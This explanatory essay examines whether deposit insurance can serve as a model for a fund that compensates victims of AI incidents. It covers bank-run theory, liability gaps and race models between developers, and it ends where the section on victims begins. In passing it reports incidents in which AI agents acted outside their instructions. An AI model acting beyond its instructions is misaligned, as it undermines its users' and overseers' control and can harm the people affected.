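# Deposit insurance as a model for a fund that pays out after AI catastrophes

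## Bank deposits, AI liability and the idea of a shared fund

Deposit insurance guarantees that bank depositors will get their money back, up to a limit, if the bank fails. Banks usually pay for it, and the state backs it. It protects savers and removes their reason to withdraw all at once. Some proposals to compensate people harmed by AI systems are modeled on deposit insurance. Under these proposals, an incident fund would pay out after a serious AI incident. Some or all of its money would come from developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Courts could hold developers liable for the harm those models cause.

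### Bank runs and what deposit insurance promises

A bank's customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, but the bank lends most of that money out for years and keeps only a small part in cash. On an ordinary day that is enough. If a large share of customers want their money in the same week, the bank has to sell loans and bonds quickly, often for less than they are worth, and it can run out of cash even if its lending was sound. The first customers to withdraw get all their money back, while the last may get little. So a depositor who thinks the bank is healthy still has a reason to withdraw if she expects the others to. When many depositors withdraw for this reason, it is called a bank run. Economists model it as a coordination game, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, so both calm and panic can sustain themselves.

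Deposit insurance removes the advantage of withdrawing money before other depositors do. In the United States, it is provided by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency. The limit was still $250,000 in September 2026, according to Wack's *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (2026), an article about community banks that plan to offer extra cover above that amount. The FDIC (2026) counted 4,238 insured banks and savings institutions in the second quarter of 2026. The number had fallen to 4,205 by the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion* (2026).

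Banks pay for the promise through regular charges, which the FDIC calls assessments. In mid-2026 the fund held $161.1 billion, the ABA Banking Journal reported. Its reserve ratio, the fund's balance divided by the deposits it insures, was 1.48%. These figures imply insured deposits of nearly $11 trillion. The law sets a minimum ratio of 1.35% and the FDIC's own target is 2%, according to regreport.info's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025). As recently as June 2024 the ratio was 1.21%, below the legal minimum, and no bank run followed.

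A fund with a cent and a half for every insured dollar could not repay everyone at once, but it doesn't need to. Few banks fail in a normal year, the FDIC recovers money by selling a failed bank's assets, and depositors believe the US government would make sure the promise to repay them was kept. Much of the reassurance comes from that belief, which industry money alone cannot create. The sceptics in Wack's article say that private schemes without government backing have an uneven record.

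### Liability and its limits

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It can arise from a contract or from tort law, which covers harm between people who may never have dealt with each other. Most tort claims are based on negligence, which means the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is strictly liable for any injuries the animal causes. Both rules compensate victims and give companies that expect to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them.

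Liability can compensate victims and deter harm only to the extent that the company can pay. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for, and the part it cannot pay does nothing to deter it. Take a hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million a year, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose at $5 billion. A safety measure that removed the danger entirely for $200 million a year would be well worth the money for society but not for the shareholders. Stricter liability rules don't help here, because the developer already loses everything it has if the catastrophe happens.

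A different weakness is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to ask whether their bank is lending recklessly, so a reckless bank can keep borrowing from them cheaply. An AI developer might likewise test its models less if its victims can count on a fund. Insurers usually respond by leaving the first part of each loss with the customer (the retention), charging riskier customers more, and inspecting. A fund that pays only for harm beyond a developer's means covers losses the developer was never going to bear, so it need not reduce the developer's caution much further. If the fund also pays for harm the developer could afford to cover, it removes an existing incentive to take care.

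Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose 10,000 households each face a one-in-a-hundred chance a year of a fire that costs $300,000. On average, there will be about 100 fires a year. If the fires are independent of each other, more than 120 will occur in only about two years out of a hundred, so an annual charge of $3,600 per household is nearly always enough. Five developers with the same odds make a much worse pool. It pays nothing in 95 years out of a hundred, but a single loss equals twenty years of average payouts. Even that calculation assumes independence, and AI losses may well be correlated, meaning that they tend to strike several members of a pool at once. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) warns that one model's failure could cause thousands of linked losses among policyholders who have nothing else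 in common.

### What a developer could pay today

OpenAI reportedly has no more than about $300 million in insurance for its litigation risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. CSIS includes both reports in its account of the market and says that specialist AI insurers will cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Meanwhile, ordinary insurers are moving to exclude AI from their standard policies.

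The settlement is some evidence against treating the largest developers as judgment-proof in general. It was five times OpenAI's reported cover, and Anthropic is still in business. But the sum was negotiated and due on a known date, and investors were keen to fund the company. After a catastrophe, the same investors might hold back, customers might leave, and a regulator might order the model offline, all in the same month. High revenue would then be a poor guide to what victims could collect, because a developer can use future sales to cover current claims only if lenders or shareholders expect those sales and provide the money now. The developer's cash holdings and any prior claims on them would matter more.

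AI companies already use contracts to cap their liability to business customers, as CSIS points out, so those customers, and eventually consumers, bear any loss above the cap.

The bankruptcy of a smaller company, Character Technologies, shows what claimants face when the money does run out. The company, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Families had sued it over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In its court papers, the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", and listed more than 200 parties as creditors or others to notify, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Such a filing normally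 freezes lawsuits against the company and leaves people with injury claims waiting to be paid alongside its other unsecured creditors. The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, since running the service was also expensive, but the cause makes little difference to a family with a pending claim.

### Who is liable under US law in late 2026

A failed bank owes each depositor a known, undisputed amount, but someone hurt by an AI system in the United States has at best an arguable legal claim to compensation.

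The Trump administration has relied heavily on that argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, both believe existing liability law would do more for safety than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for this. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, and even fewer help divide the blame between the company that built a model and the customer who instructed it when both contributed to the result.

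Older cases offer limited guidance on AI liability. US courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside the rules on defective products, as Haykel explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). Makers of self-driving systems escaped liability in most crash cases until August 2025, when a jury for the first time found Tesla partly liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system.

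Strict liability would remove the question of whether the developer was careless. Kahn found the idea gaining support in October 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions. He also says it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies to take over their customers' lines of business. Even under strict liability, a court would have to decide whether the model caused the harm and whether the developer or the user is liable. Waiting for those rulings would delay a fund's payments by years. To pay sooner, the fund would need its own rules for deciding who is owed what, a task the FDIC mostly avoids because a failed bank's records show each balance.

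### The proposal for AI guarantee schemes

The link to deposit insurance goes back at least to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020). The paper argues that under contract and tort law, defendants are generally liable only for harm they could have foreseen. Some machine-learning systems behave in ways that nobody could foresee in the legal sense, so victims may go uncompensated, or courts may stretch the rules unpredictably to help them. Either way, developers and users can't be sure of their legal position, and the law could take decades to settle.

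They propose a set of "AI guarantee schemes" that would operate alongside the courts. They took the idea from financial schemes that protect bank depositors, insurance policyholders and investors, and borrowed much of the claims process from legal scholar Tracy Pearl's proposed fund for victims of self-driving car crashes. A victim would file a claim without having to fight an opponent in court, and would give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. Appeals would be possible. The schemes would be public bodies inside the agencies that already regulate each field, such as health care or finance, at least until a broader system of AI governance existed.

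The financial design is fairly definite:

- Membership would probably be compulsory. In a voluntary scheme the least reliable companies would be the keenest to join, a problem that insurers call adverse selection.
- The scheme would be pre-funded, meaning that it would collect contributions before any incident. Collecting afterwards would burden companies just when they were already in trouble.
- The AI industry alone would pay. Neither taxpayers nor users would contribute, unless some specific policy goal required it.
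- Contributions would be risk-sensitive, so that a company more likely to cause claims would pay more. One possible basis is the compensation that victims could expect to win in court.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi are much less definite about coverage. They report the common view that such schemes should cover only substantial losses, but decline to recommend limits because too much is unknown.

The whole 2020 funding plan depends on the assumption that crises big enough to drain financial guarantee schemes and draw in the state are "a highly remote possibility in the AI context". The plan therefore concludes that the scheme will probably never need to collect more money after an incident, even as a supplement. It adds that the outlook could change with the technology, and it has. Kahn cites an Axios report from October 2026 that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were privately rehearsing their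 response to a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water, and that senior figures in the industry thought a major incident inevitable. These beliefs don't measure the risk, but they fit poorly with a fund that has no state backstop and no right to call for more money. A fund built today on the 2020 plan would be weakest in the event that most people want it for.

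The fit with banking is also looser than the name "guarantee scheme" suggests. Deposit insurance pays when a bank clearly owes money and doesn't have it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi mainly want to pay victims when the law cannot establish that anyone owes them anything, or when proving it would cost too much. Their fund fills a gap in the law, so it would be useful even if every developer were rich. A fund against judgment-proof developers would instead pay when a developer is liable but doesn't have the money. One fund could do both, but they need different triggers (the events or findings that oblige a fund to pay) and probably different amounts.

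Their case does not involve a run either. They argue that guarantees build trust, and that people will use and invest in AI more readily if they know that compensation exists. That is a reason to have a fund, but deposit insurance is so effective because a credible promise changes what frightened depositors do. "Run incentives among AI developers" is not an established term in economics or law, so anyone who uses it has to define it. By analogy with banking, developers have run incentives only if something can run out or goes to whoever moves first, and each developer has more reason to hurry when it expects the others to hurry. Even then, a promise of compensation will slow the rush only if developers are hurrying because they fear a loss that nobody will cover.

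## How deposit insurance stops a bank run

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gave economists their standard explanation of how a promise can stop a bank run. The bank in its model holds investments that carry no risk, and everyone knows what they will yield, but the bank can still fail because its customers expect it to. The arithmetic here follows a simpler version with 100 depositors from *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007).

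### A sound bank that can fail

A hundred people can each put $1 into a long-term investment. It pays $2 at the end but returns only the original $1 if sold early. Halfway through, 25 of them will need their money at once, while the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. No ordinary insurer would cover the risk of needing money early, because nobody can check whether a person's need is real.

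Someone who invests alone gets $1 if she needs the money early and $2 if she doesn't. The bank pools the hundred dollars and offers everyone a choice of $1.28 early or about $1.81 late. The average payout is lower ($1.68 against $1.75), but a cautious person prefers it because she gains 28 cents when she is short of money and gives up 19 cents when she isn't. Diamond measures her satisfaction as 1 − 1/c, where c is her payout. Her expected score is 0.391 with the bank and 0.375 without it. Under this measure, the best contract makes the late payment √2 times the early one, which gives the $1.28.

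If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of investments to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, and the 75 who waited get $1.81 each.

A bank is vulnerable to runs because it pays depositors in order of arrival, giving each one the full $1.28 until the money runs out, without knowing how many will withdraw. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early, each one who waits gets 2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f) dollars, or nothing if the early withdrawals use up the bank's assets.

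| Depositors withdrawing early | Each of them gets | Each one who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.28 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.28 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.28 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.28 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $1.28 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | $1.28 for the first 78 | nothing |

So a patient depositor does better to wait if she expects 56 or fewer withdrawals, and to run if she expects 57 or more. If everyone expects only the 25 to withdraw, the patient depositors wait and that expectation comes true. An expected run also comes true, because all 100 depositors join the line for a 78% chance of $1.28 rather than wait and get nothing.

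The bank pays out $168 in total in the calm outcome but only $100 in the run, because it has sold everything at the early price. Twenty-one people get nothing in the run. Anyone who had known a run was coming would have invested alone, which never returns less than $1. In a real economy the missing $68 stands for loans that banks call in early and production that stops, which Diamond and Dybvig saw as the main damage from bank runs.

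Almost anything can start a run, provided that everyone sees it and knows that the others see it too. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and even sunspots. Diamond adds a newspaper story that many readers know to be false, since those readers may still expect others to act on it. A slight doubt isn't enough to start a run, because a depositor who expects 27 withdrawals instead of 25 still waits. The bank could rule out runs by paying only $1 for each early withdrawal, but then its customers would gain nothing from having a bank.

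### What the guarantee changes

Before deposit insurance, banks often stopped runs by refusing to pay out, which economists call suspending convertibility. Suppose everyone knows the bank will stop after 25 withdrawals. Those who wait are then sure of $1.81 whatever the others do, so nobody runs and the bank never has to turn anyone away. This works only if the bank knows how many people will really need their money. If the number turns out to be 35, ten people with urgent bills get nothing. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when the number varies, no contract a bank can write on its own achieves the best possible sharing of risk.

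Under a guarantee, someone outside the bank promises $1.28 to everyone who withdraws early and $1.81 to everyone who waits, no matter how many withdraw. A patient depositor then gets more by waiting, however long the line is, so she and the other 74 patient depositors wait. The bank pays everybody from its own assets, and the guarantor pays nothing.

Deposit insurance prevents a run only if depositors believe that the guarantor could pay. If all 100 depositors withdrew early, the bank would owe $128 and have $100. In the 1983 model, the state covers the gap with a tax that it sets after seeing how many people withdrew. Unlike a bank, it can take money back from people who have already withdrawn their cash. The tax would take enough from people who withdraw in a run that patient depositors always do better by waiting, so the state never has to collect it when the number of urgent withdrawals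 is predictable. A private insurer cannot tax, so it must hold reserves to be believed. In Diamond's example, it would need at least $28 for every $100 deposited, held in cash rather than in the long-term investments that banks exist to fund. The FDIC's fund is far smaller than that relative to deposits and relies on the state's backing.

The guarantee costs nothing only because the bank is sound. Suppose the investments will pay $1.20 per dollar at the end instead of $2. After the 25 early withdrawals, the remaining $68 grows to $81.60, but the other depositors are guaranteed $136. They will still wait, and the guarantor will owe them about $54. Diamond and Dybvig excluded this case by assuming riskless investments. It matters to anyone designing a guarantee, because the cost depends largely on whether the banks that fail were sound to begin with.

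### How often runs bring down sound banks

Weak investments also make a run easier to start. If the bank's investments pay $2 at the end, a patient depositor runs only when she expects at least 57 withdrawals. If they pay $1.60, 42 expected withdrawals are enough to make her run. Below about $1.41, she gains by withdrawing even if every other patient depositor waits.

Goldstein and Pauzner turned this connection into a prediction in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005). The 1983 model has two possible outcomes and no way to tell which will happen. Goldstein and Pauzner made the bank's investments risky and gave each depositor her own slightly inaccurate reading of their chance of paying off. A depositor with a terrible reading withdraws whatever the others do. One with a slightly better reading knows that some of the others probably have terrible readings and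 will withdraw, so she withdraws too, and the same reasoning extends to depositors with still better readings. A similar chain of reasoning works down from depositors whose readings are so good that they would never withdraw. The two chains meet at a single threshold, and depositors run only when their readings fall below it.

Many of the runs below that threshold are still panics, because the depositors would have stayed if they had expected each other to stay. The bank's weakness leads each of them to expect the others to withdraw. Goldstein and Pauzner also show that a bank is more prone to runs if it pays more for early withdrawals, so it should pay less for them than it would if runs never happened.

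Runs on failing banks largely stopped once the government insured deposits. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) collects the balance sheets of about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Before the FDIC existed, failing banks lost an average of 13% of their deposits just before they failed. Since then, the average has been about 2%.

It is harder to establish whether those earlier runs caused sound banks to fail. Correia and colleagues looked at how much money receivers, the officials who wound up failed banks, recovered. They reasoned that if a bank was sound until its depositors panicked, its assets should have been worth roughly what it owed, and receivers often held assets for years to avoid selling cheaply. *Bank Failures*, their later survey of the field (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), reports that the assets covered only 75% of the debts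 on average. Creditors lost money in 81% of cases.

This test's weak point is that failure itself can destroy value. A receiver may be worse than the old manager at collecting loans, and the bank's customers may take their business elsewhere. Correia and colleagues calculate that runs on solvent banks account for less than 8% of the failures if failure destroyed no value. The share rises to 22% if receivership cost a tenth of the assets' value and the bank had been worth another tenth as a going concern. Nobody can observe the true loss. But even at 22%, most failures were at banks that were already insolvent or had no run, and federal examiners at the time blamed runs for fewer than 2% of the failures they classified.

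A study of failures also misses the banks that survived. For *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual US banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks had runs too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but they seldom failed. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that had a run failed. The closest match to the 1983 model is a group of 53 runs that newspapers blamed on false rumors or confusion. Only 11% of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. Strong banks borrowed from other banks, got new money from their owners, or closed temporarily while examiners checked their books.

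Fear alone therefore seems to have rarely destroyed a healthy bank, even without insurance. The Great Depression may be a partial exception, since Correia and colleagues think that a shortage of cash mattered more then than in most other periods. Runs also harmed banks that survived them. Their deposits and loans shrank by about 7% of their earlier assets for more than four years, though the effect was small at strong banks.

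Given the evidence, a guarantor should expect its promise to stop the run and give supervisors time to close a failing bank in an orderly way. The promise doesn't recover money the bank lost before the run, and most of the banks that fail will already have had large losses.

### What depositors do in a run

Depositors whose money is guaranteed sometimes run, although in the 1983 model they never do. In *Understanding Bank Runs*, Iyer and Puri (2012) studied a small cooperative bank in the Indian state of Gujarat. In March 2001 the state's largest cooperative bank failed after lending heavily to stockbrokers without proper collateral, and over the following days depositors ran on other cooperative banks. The bank in the study was in the same city as the failed bank, but had placed only 0.001% of its assets there and had no exposure to the stock market. Its customers still withdrew money for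 a few days, then stopped without the bank suspending payments or the central bank intervening.

That makes the run close to a natural experiment on how fear affects depositors. Iyer and Puri had two years of transactions, each with its date and time, so they could see who ran and in what order. India insured each depositor up to 100,000 rupees, about $2,500 at the time. Customers with balances below the limit were less likely to run than those above it, but some still ran. Among customers below the limit, those with larger balances were more likely to withdraw.

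The Indian scheme was slow, which may explain part of this. When a bank came close to failing, the central bank froze its accounts and then decided whether to close it or merge it with another. Until it decided, depositors could usually make only one withdrawal of up to 1,000 rupees, about $25. A customer with 80,000 rupees in the bank might trust the insurance completely and still want her money out before the freeze. When insurance pays late, depositors still have some advantage in withdrawing first. Others may not have known about the scheme or trusted it.

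Depositors were also less likely to run if they had held their accounts for longer or had borrowed from the bank, even if they had already repaid the loan. They were more likely to run if others in their network had. Iyer and Puri could trace who knew whom because a new customer of an Indian bank needed an introduction from an existing one. Six months after the run, only 10% of the accounts that had been drawn down were back to their old balances.

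*A Tale of Two Runs* (Iyer, Puri and Ryan, 2016) compares two runs at a single bank, one when the risk of insolvency was low and one when it was high. Borrowers and the bank's own staff were less likely than other depositors to withdraw in the low-risk run, but more likely to in the high-risk run. Loyalty seems to have kept such depositors from withdrawing when they had good reason to think the bank was safe, and inside knowledge seems to have led them to withdraw when it wasn't.

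### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California held the cash of technology companies and their investors, and had over $200 billion in assets at its height. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the $250,000 limit.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed to raise capital. The next day, customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. By the following morning they had asked to withdraw about $100 billion more, and regulators closed the bank that day.

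Diamond's example helps to show why limited cover is usually enough to prevent a run, and why it wasn't enough at SVB. Suppose insurance persuades 44 of the 75 patient depositors to wait. At most 56 people can then withdraw. Even if all 56 do, waiting still pays slightly more than running, so the uninsured have no reason to run either. The exact number would differ for a real bank, but SVB had far too few insured deposits for this to work.

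On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all SVB depositors, including the uninsured, would get their money in full. They made the same promise to depositors at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed that day. The agencies used a legal exception for failures that threaten the wider financial system, and they did not protect shareholders. Other banks were already under pressure, and research that Correia and colleagues cite found runs on 22 US banks during the turmoil.

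SVB's failure cost the insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a post on the research blog beSpacific about the Federal Reserve Inspector General's review. The law required the FDIC to charge the banking industry for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. In November 2023 the FDIC adopted a special charge based on each bank's uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, with the first $5 billion exempt, so most small banks paid nothing. Such a charge is a retrospective call, which members of a scheme must pay only after an incident. The call worked because the other banks were still in business and could afford it.

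Philip Dybvig had argued years earlier for going further than a limited guarantee, telling his business school's Olin Blog (2017) that "complete deposit insurance is better." The events of 2023 partly support him. If depositors had known on March 8 that the government would protect all their deposits, as it announced on March 12, they would have had little reason to rush to withdraw them. But the bonds SVB held would have been worth just as little. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) blamed SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks, and its own supervisors for failing to grasp how vulnerable the bank had become. A full guarantee would have given everyone more time to deal with a bank in serious trouble, but it would also have removed uninsured customers' reason to watch what SVB was doing with their money.

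### The conditions the design relies on

Deposit insurance works as well as it does because of five features of banking. A fund meant to stop a different kind of rush would need the same features or substitutes for them.

1. The claim is fixed in money. A depositor knows her balance, and so does the guarantor, so she can compare waiting with running without having to guess what an assessor or a court will award her. In Diamond's example the late payment is $1.81 and the early one $1.28. If she expected the guarantor to pay less than about 71 cents on the dollar, she would rather have the $1.28 in her hand.

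2. There is a gain from being first. It arises because the bank pays early arrivals in full and leaves the shortage to the rest. If everyone received an equal share of whatever was left, speed would gain her nothing. Banks aren't the only firms with this problem. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a company living on short-term loans can suffer the same kind of run when each lender fears that the others will refuse to renew, and that bankruptcy law protects it in much the way that suspension protects a bank.

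3. Running itself destroys value. The $68 that disappears in the example would still exist if people had waited, so a guarantor who keeps them calm also preserves the assets that will pay them. Where the loss has already happened, or would happen however calmly everyone behaved, a guarantee can only move it from one party to another.

4. The runner does not control the risk. Depositors decide when to withdraw, and the bank's managers decide whom to lend to. Protecting a depositor therefore doesn't directly make her do anything dangerous, although it can let the managers take more risk, which is why Diamond and Dybvig expected that deposit insurance would need regulation alongside it. If the person who is rushing also creates the danger, the promise that calms her may create moral hazard.

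5. No one doubts the payer. Nearly everyone has to believe the guarantee before the run starts. Diamond gives two reasons why a government can manage this: it can tax people who never agreed to contribute, and a deposit insurance law commits it in advance, whereas a rescue depends on what officials decide at the time. SVB's uninsured depositors got a rescue, and they had already run by the time officials announced it.

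## Finding the run: who would rush, and for what

Four groups might rush because of the dangers of AI. Developers may hurry to release models before their rivals. After an incident, victims may race to sue while the developer still has money. The developer's investors, customers and staff may leave. Insurers may withdraw cover, as some have begun to do. A promise of payment can calm a rush only if people are rushing because they expect others to, and the payment covers the loss they fear.

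### Two games between developers

A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers and investors to a rival that releases at once. Whether a guarantee could persuade the developer to wait depends on what it would do if it knew the rival would wait too. Two hypothetical games show why. In each, two developers decide separately whether to wait or rush, and the numbers show how well a developer does under each combination of choices. The games differ only in what a developer gets by rushing while the other waits.

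| A developer's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, in the coordination game | 3 | 2 |
| Rush, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the coordination game, a developer that expects its rival to wait gets 4 by waiting and 3 by rushing, so it waits. If it expects the rival to rush, it gets 1 by waiting and 2 by rushing, so it rushes. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both developers waiting or both rushing, like calm and panic at a bank. If a guarantor promises an extra 1.5 to any developer that waits while its rival rushes, that developer would get 2.5, more than the 2 from rushing. Waiting is then better whatever the rival does, so both developers wait and the guarantor never pays.

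In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing alone brings in 5, perhaps because the first release wins most of the market, so a developer does better by rushing even when it is certain that its rival will wait. The same promise makes waiting the better response to a rival that rushes, but rushing is still the better response to a rival that waits. So one developer rushes, and the other waits and collects the 1.5. If they can't settle which of them goes first and choose at random, in equilibrium each rushes two times in three, and both rush in four cases out of nine. No payment, however large, would keep both waiting, because a developer receives it only when its rival rushes. Making the lone rusher pay the 1.5 would work better, because rushing alone would then bring in only 3.5 and both would wait.

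In both games, the developer that held back and lost business corresponds to the insured depositor. An incident fund instead compensates people harmed by a model, so a cautious developer gets nothing from it when a rival releases first. That developer loses just as much business even if the rival's model never harms anyone.

A fund could even make rushing more attractive. Suppose a lone rusher's payoff of 3 in the coordination game consists of 4.5 in profit minus 1.5 in expected damages. If the fund covers those damages and charges both developers the same fee whether they rush or wait, then before the fee, rushing alone is worth 4.5, compared with 4 when both wait. The coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The fund adds to the incentive to rush only when it covers damages the developer could have paid itself.

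Insuring the cautious developer directly would be hard. A bank's records show who left their money in, but a developer with a weak model could claim to be holding back a strong one. The guarantor would have to know what each company had built and how much the company would have earned by releasing it.

### Which game developers are playing

We can't tell from public statements which game is closer to the truth. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival developers, soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Developers would say the same in either game, because each gets 4 if they all wait and only 2 if they all rush. People who argue that if one side doesn't build advanced AI, the other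 will, usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this assumption.

Researchers have modeled the race to develop AI for more than a decade. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had each team choose how much safety to give up for speed. Teams cut safety because finishing first is valuable, and knowing more about each other's progress can increase the danger. When the paper first circulated, a reader on an online forum compared it to the Diamond–Dybvig model because perhaps either every team would take care or every team would rush. The reader called the analogy distant and doubted that a realistic model of AI development would have those two outcomes.

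In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Under some conditions, the firms may either race at top speed or pace themselves to match safety research.

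The outcome depends on how the risk compares with the profit from speed. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as a single hazard rate and find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing together instead of pacing together.
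- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not. This cutoff is the extra growth that one firm gets by racing, whatever its rival does. When the hazard exceeds it, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival races on.
- Between the two, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves, as in a bank run.

If g is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9, and the leading firm must choose whether to slow down while its rival races. In units of the leader's starting profit, slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, and racing on is worth 0.3448. A promise worth about 2% of the firm's value, payable if it slowed and lost its lead, would be enough to make it slow down. Below the lower cutoff, a promise like that wouldn't produce lasting restraint, because both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together.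 The model includes only the firms' profits, so racing could still leave the public much worse off.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes something closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In its model, each of three labs chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on research. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three if all finish together. If all three agreed to slow down, each would gain by speeding up again. For a racing lab to accept a month's delay, the delay would have to reduce risk 33 times as much as would justify a rule binding all three labs. The prize accounts for about 94% of that gap, and the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The 94% figure partly reflects Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so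 that the labs race at an assumed speed.

Compensating the losers could slow this race if the winner paid. By Gan's formula, sharing half the prize equally among the three labs would have the same effect as making the contest half as decisive. In Gan's scenario, which isn't offered as a forecast, that would lengthen the race from 18 months to 29 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But the prize in the model is half of the industry's final value, so the labs would have to share a quarter of that value.

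The two models differ partly in what the firms can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back partly because each would notice if the other sped up, and restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer. In Gan's model, labs never react to each other once they have chosen. A guarantee for cautious developers would therefore be more likely to work if outsiders could check how far each company had got.

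In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms split limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Once the market is large enough, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In the same model, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to going slower. In Gan's less hopeful model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, and its rivals may speed up if the prize is small compared with what they already stand to keep.

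In Fudenberg and Koh's model and in Gan's, a catastrophe destroys every firm's future profits, so a payment afterwards couldn't influence how firms behave. An incident fund covers smaller disasters, which would affect the race mainly through the damages developers expect to pay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a limited disaster, even one that frightened everyone, wouldn't slow the race unless it led to liability rules or windfall clauses, which commit a company to share exceptional profits. A fund that spared developers the cost of such a disaster would weaken the effect of liability.

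Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that making AI companies set money aside for accidents would much change how fast they move. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, guesses that Altman and Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. Startups that are losing money have more to fear from falling behind than from a rare lawsuit. The guess is only an intuition, but it fits the models in which the pressure to race comes mostly from the prize for winning.

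A fund might also affect the race through the information it collects. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two labs each receive private evidence of danger. Because they fear losing their position, they tolerate too much risk before acting, and a lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) adds that a genuine warning can reveal how advanced the sender's research is, which may prompt a rival to speed up. Rewarding labs for warnings produces more of them but can make each one more likely to have this effect. A confidential channel can reduce it. So a fund that requires its members to report near misses has a reason to keep each member's reports from its competitors.

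Without a guarantee, governments can still try persuasion. In late September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes as a set of safety controls and audits with no penalties and no limit on speed. In Marketplace's *A Nobel Prize-winning economist's view of bank runs and deposit insurance* (2022), Philip Dybvig said that appeals for calm during bank runs might work but were less powerful than deposit insurance. Appeals are weaker still in a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer does better by rushing even if it is certain that its rivals will keep their word.

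### Victims racing to sue

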